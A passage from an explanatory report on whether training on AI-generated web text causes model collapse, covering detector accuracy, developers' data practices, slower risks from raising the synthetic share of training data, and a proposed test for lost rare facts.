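Dedicated detectors vary in accuracy. Binoculars, one of those Visokay and colleagues tested, caught only 15% of the AI text in a benchmark of several languages other than English. Filtering non-English pages with it would cut their AI share only from 17% to about 15%, whereas a detector that caught 90% of AI text and wrongly flagged 1% of human pages would cut it to 2%. Detectors are also least accurate on short texts. *SynthSentry* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting contamination in training data, notes that earlier studies of collapse give no way to tell whether an unlabelled corpus is contaminated.

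Even if developers could detect AI text perfectly and had to throw away the 24% of pages that contain it, the data wall would arrive only about five months sooner.

### Whether large developers meet the conditions for collapse

The experiments that show severe degradation discard the human text, train each model on the unselected output of the previous one, and repeat this for many generations. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) summarises the literature similarly and adds that the quality of the first model also matters. Large developers avoid most of these conditions. They keep their old crawls, including text from before 2022, and published training recipes use mostly human text, with a synthetic share of about a third. Developers also filter the text they generate, and they can run code and check the answers to mathematics problems. AI text has been common on the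 web for only about four years, long enough for a handful of model generations. A sudden or runaway loss of quality is therefore very unlikely.

Slower harm is plausible. A developer that keeps scaling after human text runs out will have to raise the synthetic share of its training data, and in Dohmatob and colleagues' formula doubling that share quadruples the lasting error. Repeated distillation also raises the risk if a company trains each small model mostly on the output of the one before. The risk is greatest for subjects and languages with little human text, where errors are hardest to outweigh with accurate text and detectors are weakest.

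A company could look for this damage by training the same network with and without the synthetic part of its corpus, then testing both versions on facts that only a few human pages mention. Average loss would be a poor measure because it could improve even if the model lost those facts.
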